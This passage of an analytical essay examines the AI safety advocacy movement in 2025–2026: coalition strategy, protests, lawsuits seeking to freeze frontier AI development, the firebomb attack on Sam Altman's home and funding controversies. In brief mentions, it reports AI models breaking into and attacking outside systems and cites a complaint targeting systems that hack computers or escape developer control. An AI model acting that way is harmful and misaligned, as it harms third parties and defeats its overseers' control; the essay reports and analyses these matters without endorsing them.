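He also thinks organizing the public could devalue the support that safety advocates already have, because politicians discount anger that they think donors have organized, as he argued about the calls to senators in 2025. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, a post on a conservative blog, accused donors of organizing protests that September, though a blogger's suspicion is weak evidence of what legislators believe.

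Leicht instead proposes narrow organizations that each speak for one constituency on one issue, such as workers on automation or artists on copyright. His model is Encode, which combined its identity as a youth group with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. A group with one cause is hard for others to take over, and its mistakes don't embarrass every other safety organization.

The weakness of this plan is that legislators can satisfy narrow groups one at a time. The Cruz–Blackburn compromise of June 2025 was an attempt at this, and with better drafting it might have left safety advocates with fewer allies against the ban on state AI laws. Encode doesn't fit the plan especially well either, since it also sponsored SB 1047 and fought the whole ban.

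### The case for joining one

Alex McCoy, who organized the left-wing half of Humans First until it split, calls Leicht's position a kind of "anti-politics." He told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another and that organized constituencies will determine what the law contains. In his view, the law will omit the concerns of safety advocates who stay out, and a persuasive argument will never match the industry's money and influence unless its proponents ally with groups that have power of their own.

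John Sherman, a former television producer from Baltimore who runs a group called GuardRail Now, worries most about extinction, which he learned about from an article Yudkowsky wrote for *Time* in 2023. But he thinks that to recruit people, advocates "have to take side roads to get to the destination." He imagines a family in Ohio in which the father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, a teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and a daughter wants to leave college to work in construction, while a company builds a data center behind the neighborhood school. Sherman would start with whichever of these the family cares about and let neighbors do the talking.

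McCoy attributes such problems to a single cause, a group of billionaires and executives whom nobody can hold to account. This describes AI populism well but covers only part of what safety advocates fear, because a government laboratory with an elected overseer could also lose control of a model.

The best evidence for starting with present harms comes from Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements. In a March 2026 trial, it had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction scored 14, the lowest of all. More than a quarter of the participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation.

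The trial supports Sherman's choice of starting point, but it didn't test whether people who begin with electricity or water later come to care about loss of control. Some people do come to that concern from other complaints, like the musicians in Boise who founded a branch of PauseAI after learning that AI had copied copyrighted songs. There is little sign of this on a larger scale. Opposition to data centers rose sharply between the spring and summer of 2026 without a matching rise in the share of Americans who expect AI to harm the country. A few months may be too short to see a change, but if narrower complaints do lead people to broader worries about AI, that share should eventually rise.

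Allies may also hold mistaken beliefs about AI. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that passionate people with a poor understanding of the subject would overwhelm any alliance, and gave data centers' water use as an example. Safety advocates may offend allies by correcting their figures or lose the respect of experts by repeating them. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote a Social Change Lab report on AI activism, thinks that many technical people underestimate what the public can understand, and that some are "very rude and dismissive" about involving the public.

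### Brexit, climate, abolition and the nuclear freeze

Leicht compares a safety movement to the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. That campaign united people with very different reasons behind one policy and won. But he argues that nobody could transfer their energy to another issue. He cites the UK Independence Party, which had pressed for the referendum but had weak results in the years after it.

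That party did collapse, but much of its energy survived. Its former leader, Nigel Farage, founded another party, now called Reform UK, which won 14% of the vote in the 2024 general election with a campaign mostly about immigration. The comparison is also less discouraging if safety advocates need only one victory. Leicht wrote that they had no goal as ambitious as leaving the EU, but a month later the Future of Life Institute's statement gave them one, a prohibition on superintelligence. The aftermath of Brexit is more worrying for them. Leave voters had not agreed on what leaving meant, and Parliament argued about it for more than three years. A coalition that wants to stop AI "until it is safe" could similarly disagree about what counts as safe.

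People who favor a broad movement prefer the comparison with climate change. Rogers says climate groups differ over tactics but are united by the aim of slowing and reversing global heating. Climate groups have also persuaded people to care about a distant danger by connecting it with an immediate one, such as traffic fumes. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, Social Change Lab says AI campaigners should make similar connections, for example between wrongful arrests caused by biased algorithms and insiders' warnings about existential risk.

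Traffic fumes and global heating have the same cause, so cutting the number of gasoline cars reduces both, but AI's harms seldom have a common remedy. For example, a rule that makes data centers pay for their own power lines doesn't make any model easier to control. Climate campaigners can also measure emissions and temperatures, which gives them the visible results that Leicht says a safety movement would lack.

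Felix De Simone, an organizer at PauseAI's American branch who began his career in environmental policy, says climate change has become polarized and that AI must not go the same way. This may have already started, since fear that AI will end humanity rose among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but not among conservatives. A coalition of mostly left-wing groups could widen the gap.

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, sees the campaign against slavery as a model. A small number of people, including former slaves, lawyers and members of Parliament, combined lobbying with a popular campaign against a trade that was deeply embedded in the economy. They also stayed together when they changed their demand from ending the slave trade to ending slavery itself. This is evidence against Leicht's claim that movements can't adapt, although the second demand followed more obviously from the first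 than one technical rule for AI follows from another. The bigger problem with the comparison is that the campaign took about fifty years, while many safety advocates think they have a few. The campaign's founding committee met in 1787, Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and full abolition took about three more decades.

The campaign for a nuclear freeze may be a closer match than any of these. In *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the new protest group Irreplaceable recalls that a million people gathered in New York's Central Park in June 1982 and says that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink." The freeze campaign united people who feared annihilation with people who wanted arms money spent on something else, and it made a simple demand. But the two governments never adopted the freeze. Five years after the rally, they signed a treaty eliminating one class of missiles,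 and historians still disagree about how much the protesters contributed to it.

### Combining reasons and combining demands

Bundling many AI harms into one bill, campaign or slogan can mean combining people's reasons for a single demand or combining several demands. Combining reasons is much safer for AI safety advocates.

De Simone calls PauseAI's American branch a big tent that welcomes people with any concern about AI, provided they agree with the group's proposed solutions. An illustrator who wants to stop companies from copying drawings can join, and so can someone who expects extinction, but both have to call for a pause. This requirement partly addresses Leicht's worry about capture, since a new member can't replace the pause with a demand for royalties. It also limits the group's size, because many opponents of AI don't want a pause.

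The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* also gave many reasons in its preamble but made only one demand. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, Geoffrey Hinton, the actor Stephen Fry and the singer Kate Bush. TheWrap reports that the campaign's website also quotes people who did not sign, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, on the dangers of superintelligence.

Supporters can adapt the message while keeping the demand, as the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt did in a video about signing. He asked why companies couldn't build one AI tool for curing diseases and another for national security. He blamed the companies' greed, but his question raises the distinction safety advocates draw between narrow tools and general superintelligence.

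Signing requires no sacrifice, though, and the signers could divide over the two conditions for lifting the prohibition, scientific agreement and public support. Religious conservatives who object to superintelligence on principle would probably still oppose it even if both were met, while other signers might accept it as soon as the public did. The signers don't have to settle this until a government takes up their proposal.

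The data center bill that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez put forward in March 2026 made the end of its moratorium depend on safety, shared economic gains and electricity prices. Nat Purser, quoted in Transformer, called the bill a "progressive policy grab bag" that applied one solution to many distinct problems. Legislators can trade such demands against one another. Leicht points out that environmental and labor groups will prevail when there are trade-offs, because they have bigger lobbies and constituencies than catastrophic risk does. If a committee had the votes to help laid-off workers or to require testing of frontier models, but not both, its members would hear from far more people about the workers.

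Bundling also changes what "existential" means. Sanders talked about existential risk at length when he announced the bill. Ocasio-Cortez applied the word to immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs, and Kamala Harris had stretched it similarly in 2023. The word may be fair for someone whose face appears in a pornographic deepfake, but once it also covers electricity costs, a politician can claim to have dealt with an existential threat by lowering power bills. Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, expected Sanders to hand the leadership of left-wing populism to Ocasio-Cortez and wondered whether safety concerns would survive.

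So far, some populists have taken up safety advocates' concerns. On September 3, 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. This is much closer to what safety advocates want than a halt to construction. Sanders was always the populist most likely to do this, but others have since adopted similar language. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quotes a congresswoman who asked in November how many more AI engineers and scientists had to warn of "the catastrophic consequences of inaction." By then Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and AI models had broken into real systems, so events may have done more than the coalition to spread this concern.

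The coalition also lacks trust. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development." A reader who replied to Hashim's article suggested that safety advocates earn trust by making trades. The reader thought people believed Sanders about extinction because he also took up environmental complaints that safety advocates find unimportant, which made it hard to accuse him of promoting the industry. Safety groups have been slow to offer such trades. When California's artists wanted help with their copyright bill, AB 412, the groups that had welcomed actors' support for SB 1047 gave little visible help.

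### Protests from 2025 to 2026

PauseAI's early protests were small and brief, and some activists wanted actions that companies would find harder to ignore. In 2025 a handful of people in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, who was inspired by Gandhi's fasts, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. The strikers appealed to the companies rather than the government. Trazzi told Transformer that a one-day protest doesn't pressure a company, and that you do that "by actually being annoying." The strikes brought press coverage, but the companies kept developing frontier models.

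Larger protests followed in 2026, some organized around catastrophic risk and others around many complaints.

| Date and place | Organizers | Main message | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, London | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | Pause AI; put the public in control | About 300 |
| March, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Companies should pause if their rivals do | About 200 |
| October 20, across the United States | Irreplaceable and 18 partner groups | Freeze AI, for many reasons | 50 cities and campuses; about two dozen people at OpenAI |
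| November 21, London | PauseAI | Pause advanced AI | Hundreds, perhaps 1,000 |
| December 5, London | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug | State control of AI; limits on data centers | Hundreds |

Trazzi organized the March protest. Its demand was reasonable from a company's point of view, since no developer would have to stop alone, but it was hard to turn into a chant. The crowd was mostly male and nearly all white, according to Transformer. McCoy thinks organizers should build a movement around people AI has already hurt, because they will fight hardest. He says conversations about extinction among rich San Francisco technologists won't bring hundreds of people to a protest.

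By November this prediction looked too pessimistic, at least for London. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports that PauseAI's rally there drew about 1,000 people, while Anadolu, in *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, puts it in the hundreds. A 33-year-old marcher told Anadolu that he was worried about existential risk, though he knew it sounded crazy and like science fiction. Two weeks later, the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion also drew hundreds to a march to Downing Street, where it raised the energy use of data centers alongside its demand for government control of AI. These counts are rough and many things affect turnout, but the broader message doesn't seem to have attracted a larger crowd.

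The October walkout was a more ambitious attempt at a broad coalition. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national unions had founded Irreplaceable in August, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). The group's partners for the walkout included National Nurses United, the Women's March and Food & Water Watch, as well as Stop the AI Race. On its website, the group put warnings from AI researchers and executives about human extinction above complaints about lost jobs, the climate and surveillance. It promised that "we will not give up our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives."

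KQED found about two dozen protesters at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, with signs including "Water For People, Not Data Centers." Nobody has published a total for the walkout's 50 locations, so it may have been much larger than the crowd at OpenAI suggests. Still, some partner groups have very large memberships, and few of their members came to one of the most obvious places to protest.

Social Change Lab's theory would have predicted a stronger movement. In 2025 the group listed five things a movement needs: grievances, an event that makes people act, leaders with a story to tell, resources and a political opening. It thought AI's critics were short of most of these because people were more infatuated with chatbots than afraid of them. By the autumn of 2026, a majority of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life, insiders' warnings had spread worldwide, Sanders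 was giving speeches about superintelligence, and Congress was about to change hands.

The data center fight in Howell Township drew hundreds of people in 2025 without most of these advantages, but the township had a planning commission that could reject the project. Protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters could not vote on anything or address anyone obliged to listen. This suggests that safety advocates need a decision ordinary people can influence, and need it at least as much as a broader message. A state legislature's vote on testing frontier models would be such a decision, if campaigners could bring people to the hearing as California's artists did for AB 412.

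### Suing companies over their own warnings

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits from this coalition asked a judge in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) was the first report of the suit. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable's education fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and former Tea Party organizer Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI. Their lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

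They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a court to forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they want the court to find unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves, known as recursive self-improvement
- developing superintelligence or AI that matches people at most mental work
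- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the health or comfort of the community. They want a court order to stop it, not damages.

Much of the case depends on what the companies' leaders have said about their own products. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) states of the companies' warnings, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," and then quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world." It also cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly," and a document Anthropic filed that week for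 its planned share sale, which warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

A lawsuit by the consumer group Public Citizen and a child-safety group treats AI executives' warnings as admissions. This is a considerable gain for safety advocates, because many critics of the industry regard such warnings as advertising. The lawsuit also makes the warnings riskier for the companies. A company could tell the court that its chief executive exaggerated, but it would then have to explain this to the public and its investors. Believing the warnings hasn't made Public Citizen any friendlier to the people who give them. Before the lawsuit, when the industry warned about attacks on hospitals and water systems, JB Branch, who works on AI policy for Public Citizen, said that companies could not fight regulation "and then cry for help."

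None of the five practices concerns jobs, copyright or water. Irreplaceable had asked people to walk out over their careers and backyards, but three weeks later its education fund filed a complaint about loss of control and catastrophic misuse. The safety advocates' concern displaced the others, the reverse of what Leicht predicted. But this is only one case, and the lawyers who wrote the complaint, including one from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, didn't have to bargain with a union or win a vote in committee. Public Citizen's announcement of the suit, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), mentioned biological weapons and cyberattacks in its headline, dangers that are easier to picture than extinction.

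The suit faces several legal difficulties. California lets private plaintiffs use this law only if the practice has cost them money or property, which is probably why the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to address the dangers of AI. A judge may also hesitate to halt a whole industry under a law on business practices when Congress has chosen not to regulate it. An executive's guess about the future doesn't prove that a company is breaking the law now, so the plaintiffs also rely on incidents in which AI models attacked outside systems. If the court calls the danger too speculative, the companies will cite the ruling to legislators. Even if the plaintiffs lose, company lawyers may advise executives and engineers to say less about risk, which would deprive safety advocates of some of their best evidence.

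Public officials have brought similar cases that began with harm to children. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of addicting young users and giving them guidance on self-harm. In September the state asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight more states sued in October over chatbots that they say coached users to hurt themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order against self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values. These cases are the clearest examples so far of Sherman's side roads, because attorneys general started with a complaint that parents readily understand and then sought limits on frontier development.

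After Florida's September request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards. Florida does not deserve all the credit, because Coxon's resignation and the warnings from Anthropic's staff came in the same month, and Altman had said that people could lose control of the future to AI.

A lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to a CBS News report cited by Bot Mutiny. If the claim succeeds, companies could face legal trouble for jointly agreeing to the kind of pause that Stop the AI Race demanded in March. A pause imposed by a court or Congress would be legally safer for them, so even companies that want to slow down may need the public pressure that safety advocates are trying to build.

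## How violence and funding links are used to discredit safety advocates

AI safety advocates need public pressure, and their opponents use two accusations to make them look unfit to lead it. Some blame the advocates' warnings about extinction for violence against AI executives. Others describe citizens' groups that oppose AI as fronts for a few rich donors. The advocates mostly accept the facts that each accusation starts from.

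### The firebomb at Sam Altman's gate

At about 3:37 a.m. on April 10, 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's property in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate but hurt nobody. Less than an hour and a half later, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and, according to security staff, said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, who was carrying kerosene, incendiary devices and a three-part document.

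*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), the FBI's statement to the court, describes the document's three parts. In the first, "Your Last Warning," Moreno-Gama apparently wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that since he was urging others to kill, "I must lead by example." He listed the names and apparent addresses of AI executives and investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction," and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

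Fear of extinction was therefore a stated motive, mixed with hostility toward the people in charge. In an earlier online post quoted by jasmi.news, Moreno-Gama called AI executives "sociopaths/psychopaths" and told readers, "These people are almost nothing like you." This language is closer to AI populism than to technical arguments about loss of control. His public defender, Diamond Ward, attributes the attack to a mental health crisis and says Moreno-Gama had been advocating "peaceful measures," according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*.

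Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that includes firebombs. The San Francisco district attorney also charged him with attempted murder, to which he pleaded not guilty. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) quotes the chief federal prosecutor in San Francisco promising to treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials. Ward says the case is a property crime at best. By July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), she was saying that her client had suffered from acute psychosis, and the judge had set a preliminary hearing for August 19.

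The evidence is poor for a second attack on Altman's home two days later, which many accounts include. Police arrested two people in their twenties after gunfire in the neighborhood. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (Shapiro, 2026) cites police as saying that shots hit the house. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News (2026) that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated his home was the target. The initial charge was negligent discharge of a gun, which doesn't suggest a planned attack.

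A shooting in Indianapolis a few days before the firebombing had a clearer political message. Someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a city councilman who had backed a data center in his district, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS." The note gave no sign of concern about superintelligence, so the extinction warnings that some people blame for the attack on Altman don't appear to explain this shooting.

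### The threat that locked down OpenAI

The case closest to organized activism came five months earlier. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had founded Stop AI in 2024 after Holly Elmore expelled them from PauseAI, which forbids the illegal protests they wanted to hold. In February 2025, police arrested Reichstadter and two other Stop AI members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.

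That November, Kirchner allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders during an argument in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Callers then told police that he was threatening to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people." OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place, and Stop AI itself alerted security staff at the major AI companies. No attack followed, and Kirchner disappeared. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that he was still missing in April.

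PauseAI prohibited breaking the law, while Stop AI prohibited only violence. Both removed people who broke these rules, but neither could control what a former member did next. An expulsion also does little for a group's reputation when outsiders can barely tell the two groups apart.

### Condemned by activists, cheered by strangers

Safety groups quickly condemned the firebombing. The head of the Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" that same day in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

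PauseAI had more to explain because Moreno-Gama had belonged to its public chat server for about two years. In December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) counts 34 messages from him, none with an explicit call to violence, though moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had no role in the group and attended none of its events. After the attack, a moderator banned him and began deleting his messages, as the group does with anyone it bans, but stopped when colleagues realized that investigators might want them. Stop AI reported that Moreno-Gama had joined its forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when someone said it would.

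Elsewhere online, many people with no connection to either group were delighted. One user on X called Moreno-Gama and Luigi Mangione, who is awaiting trial for the killing of a health insurance executive, "heroes." On Instagram, some people joked under their full names, and one asked, "Where can we support their bail fund?" According to Transformer, Brian Merchant, a labor-minded critic of the AI industry, saw the episode as a story about billionaires whom democracy barely restrains, which appealed to people with no interest in AI safety.

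Comments like these show where some of the feeling comes from, though not how common it is. The people who knew the extinction argument best condemned the attack, while much of the applause came from people who were glad to see a rich chief executive attacked. Safety advocates can therefore be blamed for a hatred of technology billionaires that they did not create.

### Who got the blame

Company leaders and officials mostly blamed the way people talk about AI. OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences." Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly disagreed, according to Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*. Wolfe objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers" and suggesting that they shouldn't voice their concerns, but he softened his view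 of Lehane's remarks after reading them in full. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, made the accusation most directly. She told Goldman that people like Eliezer Yudkowsky, who insist that extinction is imminent, should not be surprised when someone takes extreme action. She conceded Elmore never advocates violence, but thought apocalyptic language could radicalize "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose."

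She may be right about Moreno-Gama, whose document repeats the argument about extinction. But the same accusation would apply to OpenAI and other AI companies. Altman signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war, and Nolan (2026) points out in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* that AI companies have spent years telling the public their technology is dangerous. If such warnings are too inflammatory to publish, the companies would have to stop issuing them too. A warning can also be true even if someone who hears it turns violent. People need to be able to describe a real danger, though they can choose how they do it.

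Some advocates have chosen their words carelessly. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, the former television producer who favors "side roads" to extinction risk, as its director of public engagement. Transformer reports that the center parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips spread of a podcast in which he said people ought to respond to the AI race by going to the companies' laboratories to "burn them down." Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. The center acted quickly, but opponents can still use the clip to portray the movement as violent.

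Supporters of AI use heated language too. In a 2023 manifesto, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called slowing AI down "a form of murder." Velislava Hillman and Nick Couldry, writing for ZNetwork, worry about a label applied to critics of AI, "anti-tech extremism." They say it groups teachers, novelists and towns short of water with violent people, so that officials can treat them as a threat without answering their concerns. American intelligence bulletins already warn of "anti-tech violent extremist activity."

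Researchers writing for GNET, a network that studies extremism, describe the attack on Sam Altman as part of a longer pattern of anti-technology attacks, most of which went unnoticed. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend of AI-related violence at the time.

### Does organizing prevent violence?

PauseAI replied that peaceful movements make violence less likely. Without them, it argued, frightened people would act alone, with nobody "urging restraint." Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that her group's work was now more important because it gave people "something other than violence to do." Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, cited the Luddites, English textile workers who, in his account, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machinery.

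Moreno-Gama's case gives this argument little support. He had found two groups that offered nonviolent ways to act, but he took part in neither. A defender of PauseAI could answer that people don't make the news when campaigning diverts them from violence. That is true, but it makes the theory hard to test.

Transformer compares AI with climate change. Activists have described the climate as an existential emergency for decades, yet oil executives have not faced the violence one might expect if such messages reliably radicalized people. The comparison is a fair reply to Weiss-Blatt, but it is weaker evidence that organizing prevented violence, because climate change is slower and has fewer famous individuals to blame than an AI race among a handful of companies.

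### The radical flank effect

Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's most extreme members help or hurt its moderates. Extremists can make moderates look reasonable, so officials and donors prefer to deal with the moderates, but they can also discredit the whole cause. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist, told Duffy that radical outbursts have sometimes given moderates more credibility. He thought the AI movement was gaining "visibility and leverage" even as people criticized its fringe.

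Research on other movements supports both possibilities. Herbert Haines found that outside donations to moderate American civil rights groups rose between 1957 and 1970 as Black radicals became more prominent. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg described imaginary protest movements to participants. Support for a movement's moderate faction increased when another faction used radical tactics, but not when that faction had a radical agenda without radical tactics.

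Other results are less encouraging. Omar Wasow's 2020 study of the 1960s found that violent protests pushed white voters toward the Republicans, as public attention moved from civil rights to crime and disorder. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared about a hundred mass nonviolent campaigns, most of them against governments. They found that armed groups fighting alongside these campaigns had no consistent direct effect on their success, but tended to reduce participation.

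These findings can all be true, because moderates may gain support relative to radicals while their common cause loses votes. PauseAI could attract more donors after an attack and still find it harder to get a bill passed.

A lone attacker also differs from the radicals in most of this research. Officials in the 1960s could make concessions to moderate civil rights leaders in the hope of weakening the radicals' appeal, but nobody could expect to stop another attacker like Moreno-Gama by negotiating with PauseAI. Safety advocates will therefore probably get less of the benefit that Haines found, while still risking being discredited.

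So far the firebombing seems to have done safety advocates little visible damage. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans expecting more harm than good from AI was almost the same in September as in March. In May, a month after the attack, more than 60 of Donald Trump's allies asked him for mandatory tests of powerful models. Neither fact rules out private damage, such as a legislator who quietly stopped meeting with advocates. A successful assassination could also do much more harm to their cause.

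### Fronts for rich donors

Critics accuse grassroots groups of being a front for effective altruist donors. Andreessen has dismissed warnings about AI as propaganda fueled by "unaccountable dark money." The association can hurt these groups because effective altruists have enemies in several places. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley considers them nearly as hostile to business as Senator Elizabeth Warren, and that people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil."

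The financial links are real. Mickle reports in *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, have funded some of the established organizations that newcomers to the movement find. PauseAI's American branch receives some money from effective altruists. Goldman reports that the Future of Life Institute is the largest single funder of the international PauseAI. The Alliance for Secure AI Action, which educates people about AI, takes donations from individuals with ties to effective altruism.

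Calling these groups fronts implies not only that they have rich donors, but also that their members aren't really angry or that the donors tell them what to be angry about. The people Mickle interviewed don't fit that description very well. Bart Snyder, one of the two Indiana farmers, sued to stop the data center planned near his house and paid for a campaign against three officials who had supported it. The director of the Sierra Club's Grand Canyon chapter said that people had called her many things in her years of activism, but that "doomers" was new.

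In other cases donors' money and sincere concern are hard to separate. Michael Grayston, the pastor in Austin, was already troubled by what an AI companion had done to a friend's marriage when he invited the leader of the Alliance for Secure AI Action to speak at his church. The talk persuaded him that the technology had a dark side, and he later spoke at other churches and helped write materials for religious leaders. The alliance probably broadened his worries and gave him ways to act on them. PauseAI grew from five active American groups to 30 in about a year. Donations may have made that easier, but the growth also depended on volunteers such as the Boise musicians.

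PauseAI answers questions about its independence by inviting scrutiny. "We have nothing to hide," it wrote after the attack on Altman. Humans First has more difficulty defending its independence, because the Center for AI Safety helped create it and lent it money before it presented itself as a group of grassroots conservatives. Amy Kremer, its chair, says the harm done by social media inspired her to join. She may well be sincere, but a protester in New Jersey wouldn't learn from her explanation who started the organization. Groups like this could remove much of the suspicion by naming their founders and funders on the first page of their websites.

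### The industry's purchased supporters

The AI industry also pays for public support. Build American AI is an advocacy group tied to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs backed by venture capitalists and AI executives. (Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.) By the spring of 2026, the network claimed to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer. Build American AI used advertising to build a list of 500,000 supporters.

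Some of those people no doubt want faster AI development. But the size of a list built this way depends partly on how much advertising the organizer can afford, and joining may take only a click. A legislator who wants to know which group could bring a crowd to a hearing would learn more from the ten volunteers in PauseAI's Boise branch than from a list of 500,000 names.

The same skepticism should apply to safety groups. The sponsors of California's safety bill SB 1047 gave influencers talking points and a draft script, so some of their videos were not spontaneous either. But independent polls find that more Americans dislike AI than like it, which makes a claim of popular anger easier to believe than a claim of popular enthusiasm. The polls don't show that those Americans support any particular safety group.

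Donors' motives also differ. Investors in AI companies stand to make money if regulation is light, while Moskovitz and Omidyar have no obvious financial gain from a pause. But much of the safety faction's election money comes from Anthropic, which sells AI models and could benefit from rules that its rivals find harder to meet.

### Andrew Ng and the example of nuclear power

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI scientist, educator and investor, objects to how campaigners choose their arguments. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he thinks they are wrong. He is more worried by organizations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI." His example, apparently Social Change Lab's trial, is a large British study in which arguments about extinction did badly and arguments about the environment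 did well. He also accuses large AI companies of exaggerating dangers to block free, open models that compete with theirs.

Testing messages is ordinary politics, and companies do it constantly. If a campaigner learns that parents respond to true stories about chatbots and children, it isn't dishonest to tell those stories. Ng's complaint is stronger when the chosen message is false, or when campaigners don't believe it matters. Someone who thinks water use is trivial but talks about it to recruit people for a fight against superintelligence is misleading them. Sherman's side roads come close to this if the people he recruits never learn his ultimate goal.

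Ng then warns that propaganda leads to bad laws and compares AI with nuclear power. He says oil companies worked for years to make people afraid of nuclear energy, and that this fear held back reactors. He adds that the fuels used instead caused millions of early deaths from air pollution and emitted a great deal of carbon dioxide.

The death toll is believable. Coal kills far more people than nuclear power per unit of electricity, and the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that reactors had prevented about 1.8 million deaths. Ng's explanation is weaker. American utilities were canceling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, because construction and borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Gulf and Exxon had nuclear businesses of their own, so not all oil companies were opposed to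 nuclear power. Many people also feared nuclear power because of the bomb, without any prompting from oil companies.

How well the comparison fits AI also depends on which rule Ng has in mind. Nuclear power replaced coal, which was already killing people, so the harm from delay can be estimated from the coal utilities burned instead. Delaying a frontier model might postpone new medicines, but nobody can yet say how many or by how long. Engineers also understand how a reactor can fail much better than anyone understands what a very capable AI model might do. Most frontier bills would require tests, safety plans and incident reports, which would cost developers far less than the canceled reactors cost utilities. An indefinite pause would be a closer match, because it could sacrifice large benefits if the danger turned out to be small.

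Data centers fit Ng's comparison best. Americans oppose local data centers even more than local nuclear plants, some of the most repeated claims about data centers' water use are misleading, and a moratorium stops construction outright. Andy Masley agrees with Ng on this point, though he fears catastrophic AI risk. Ng, however, proposes a federal law that would override state limits on AI development. It would remove state rules for frontier models, but towns could still use zoning against data centers.

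## Campaign money and votes in the 2026 elections

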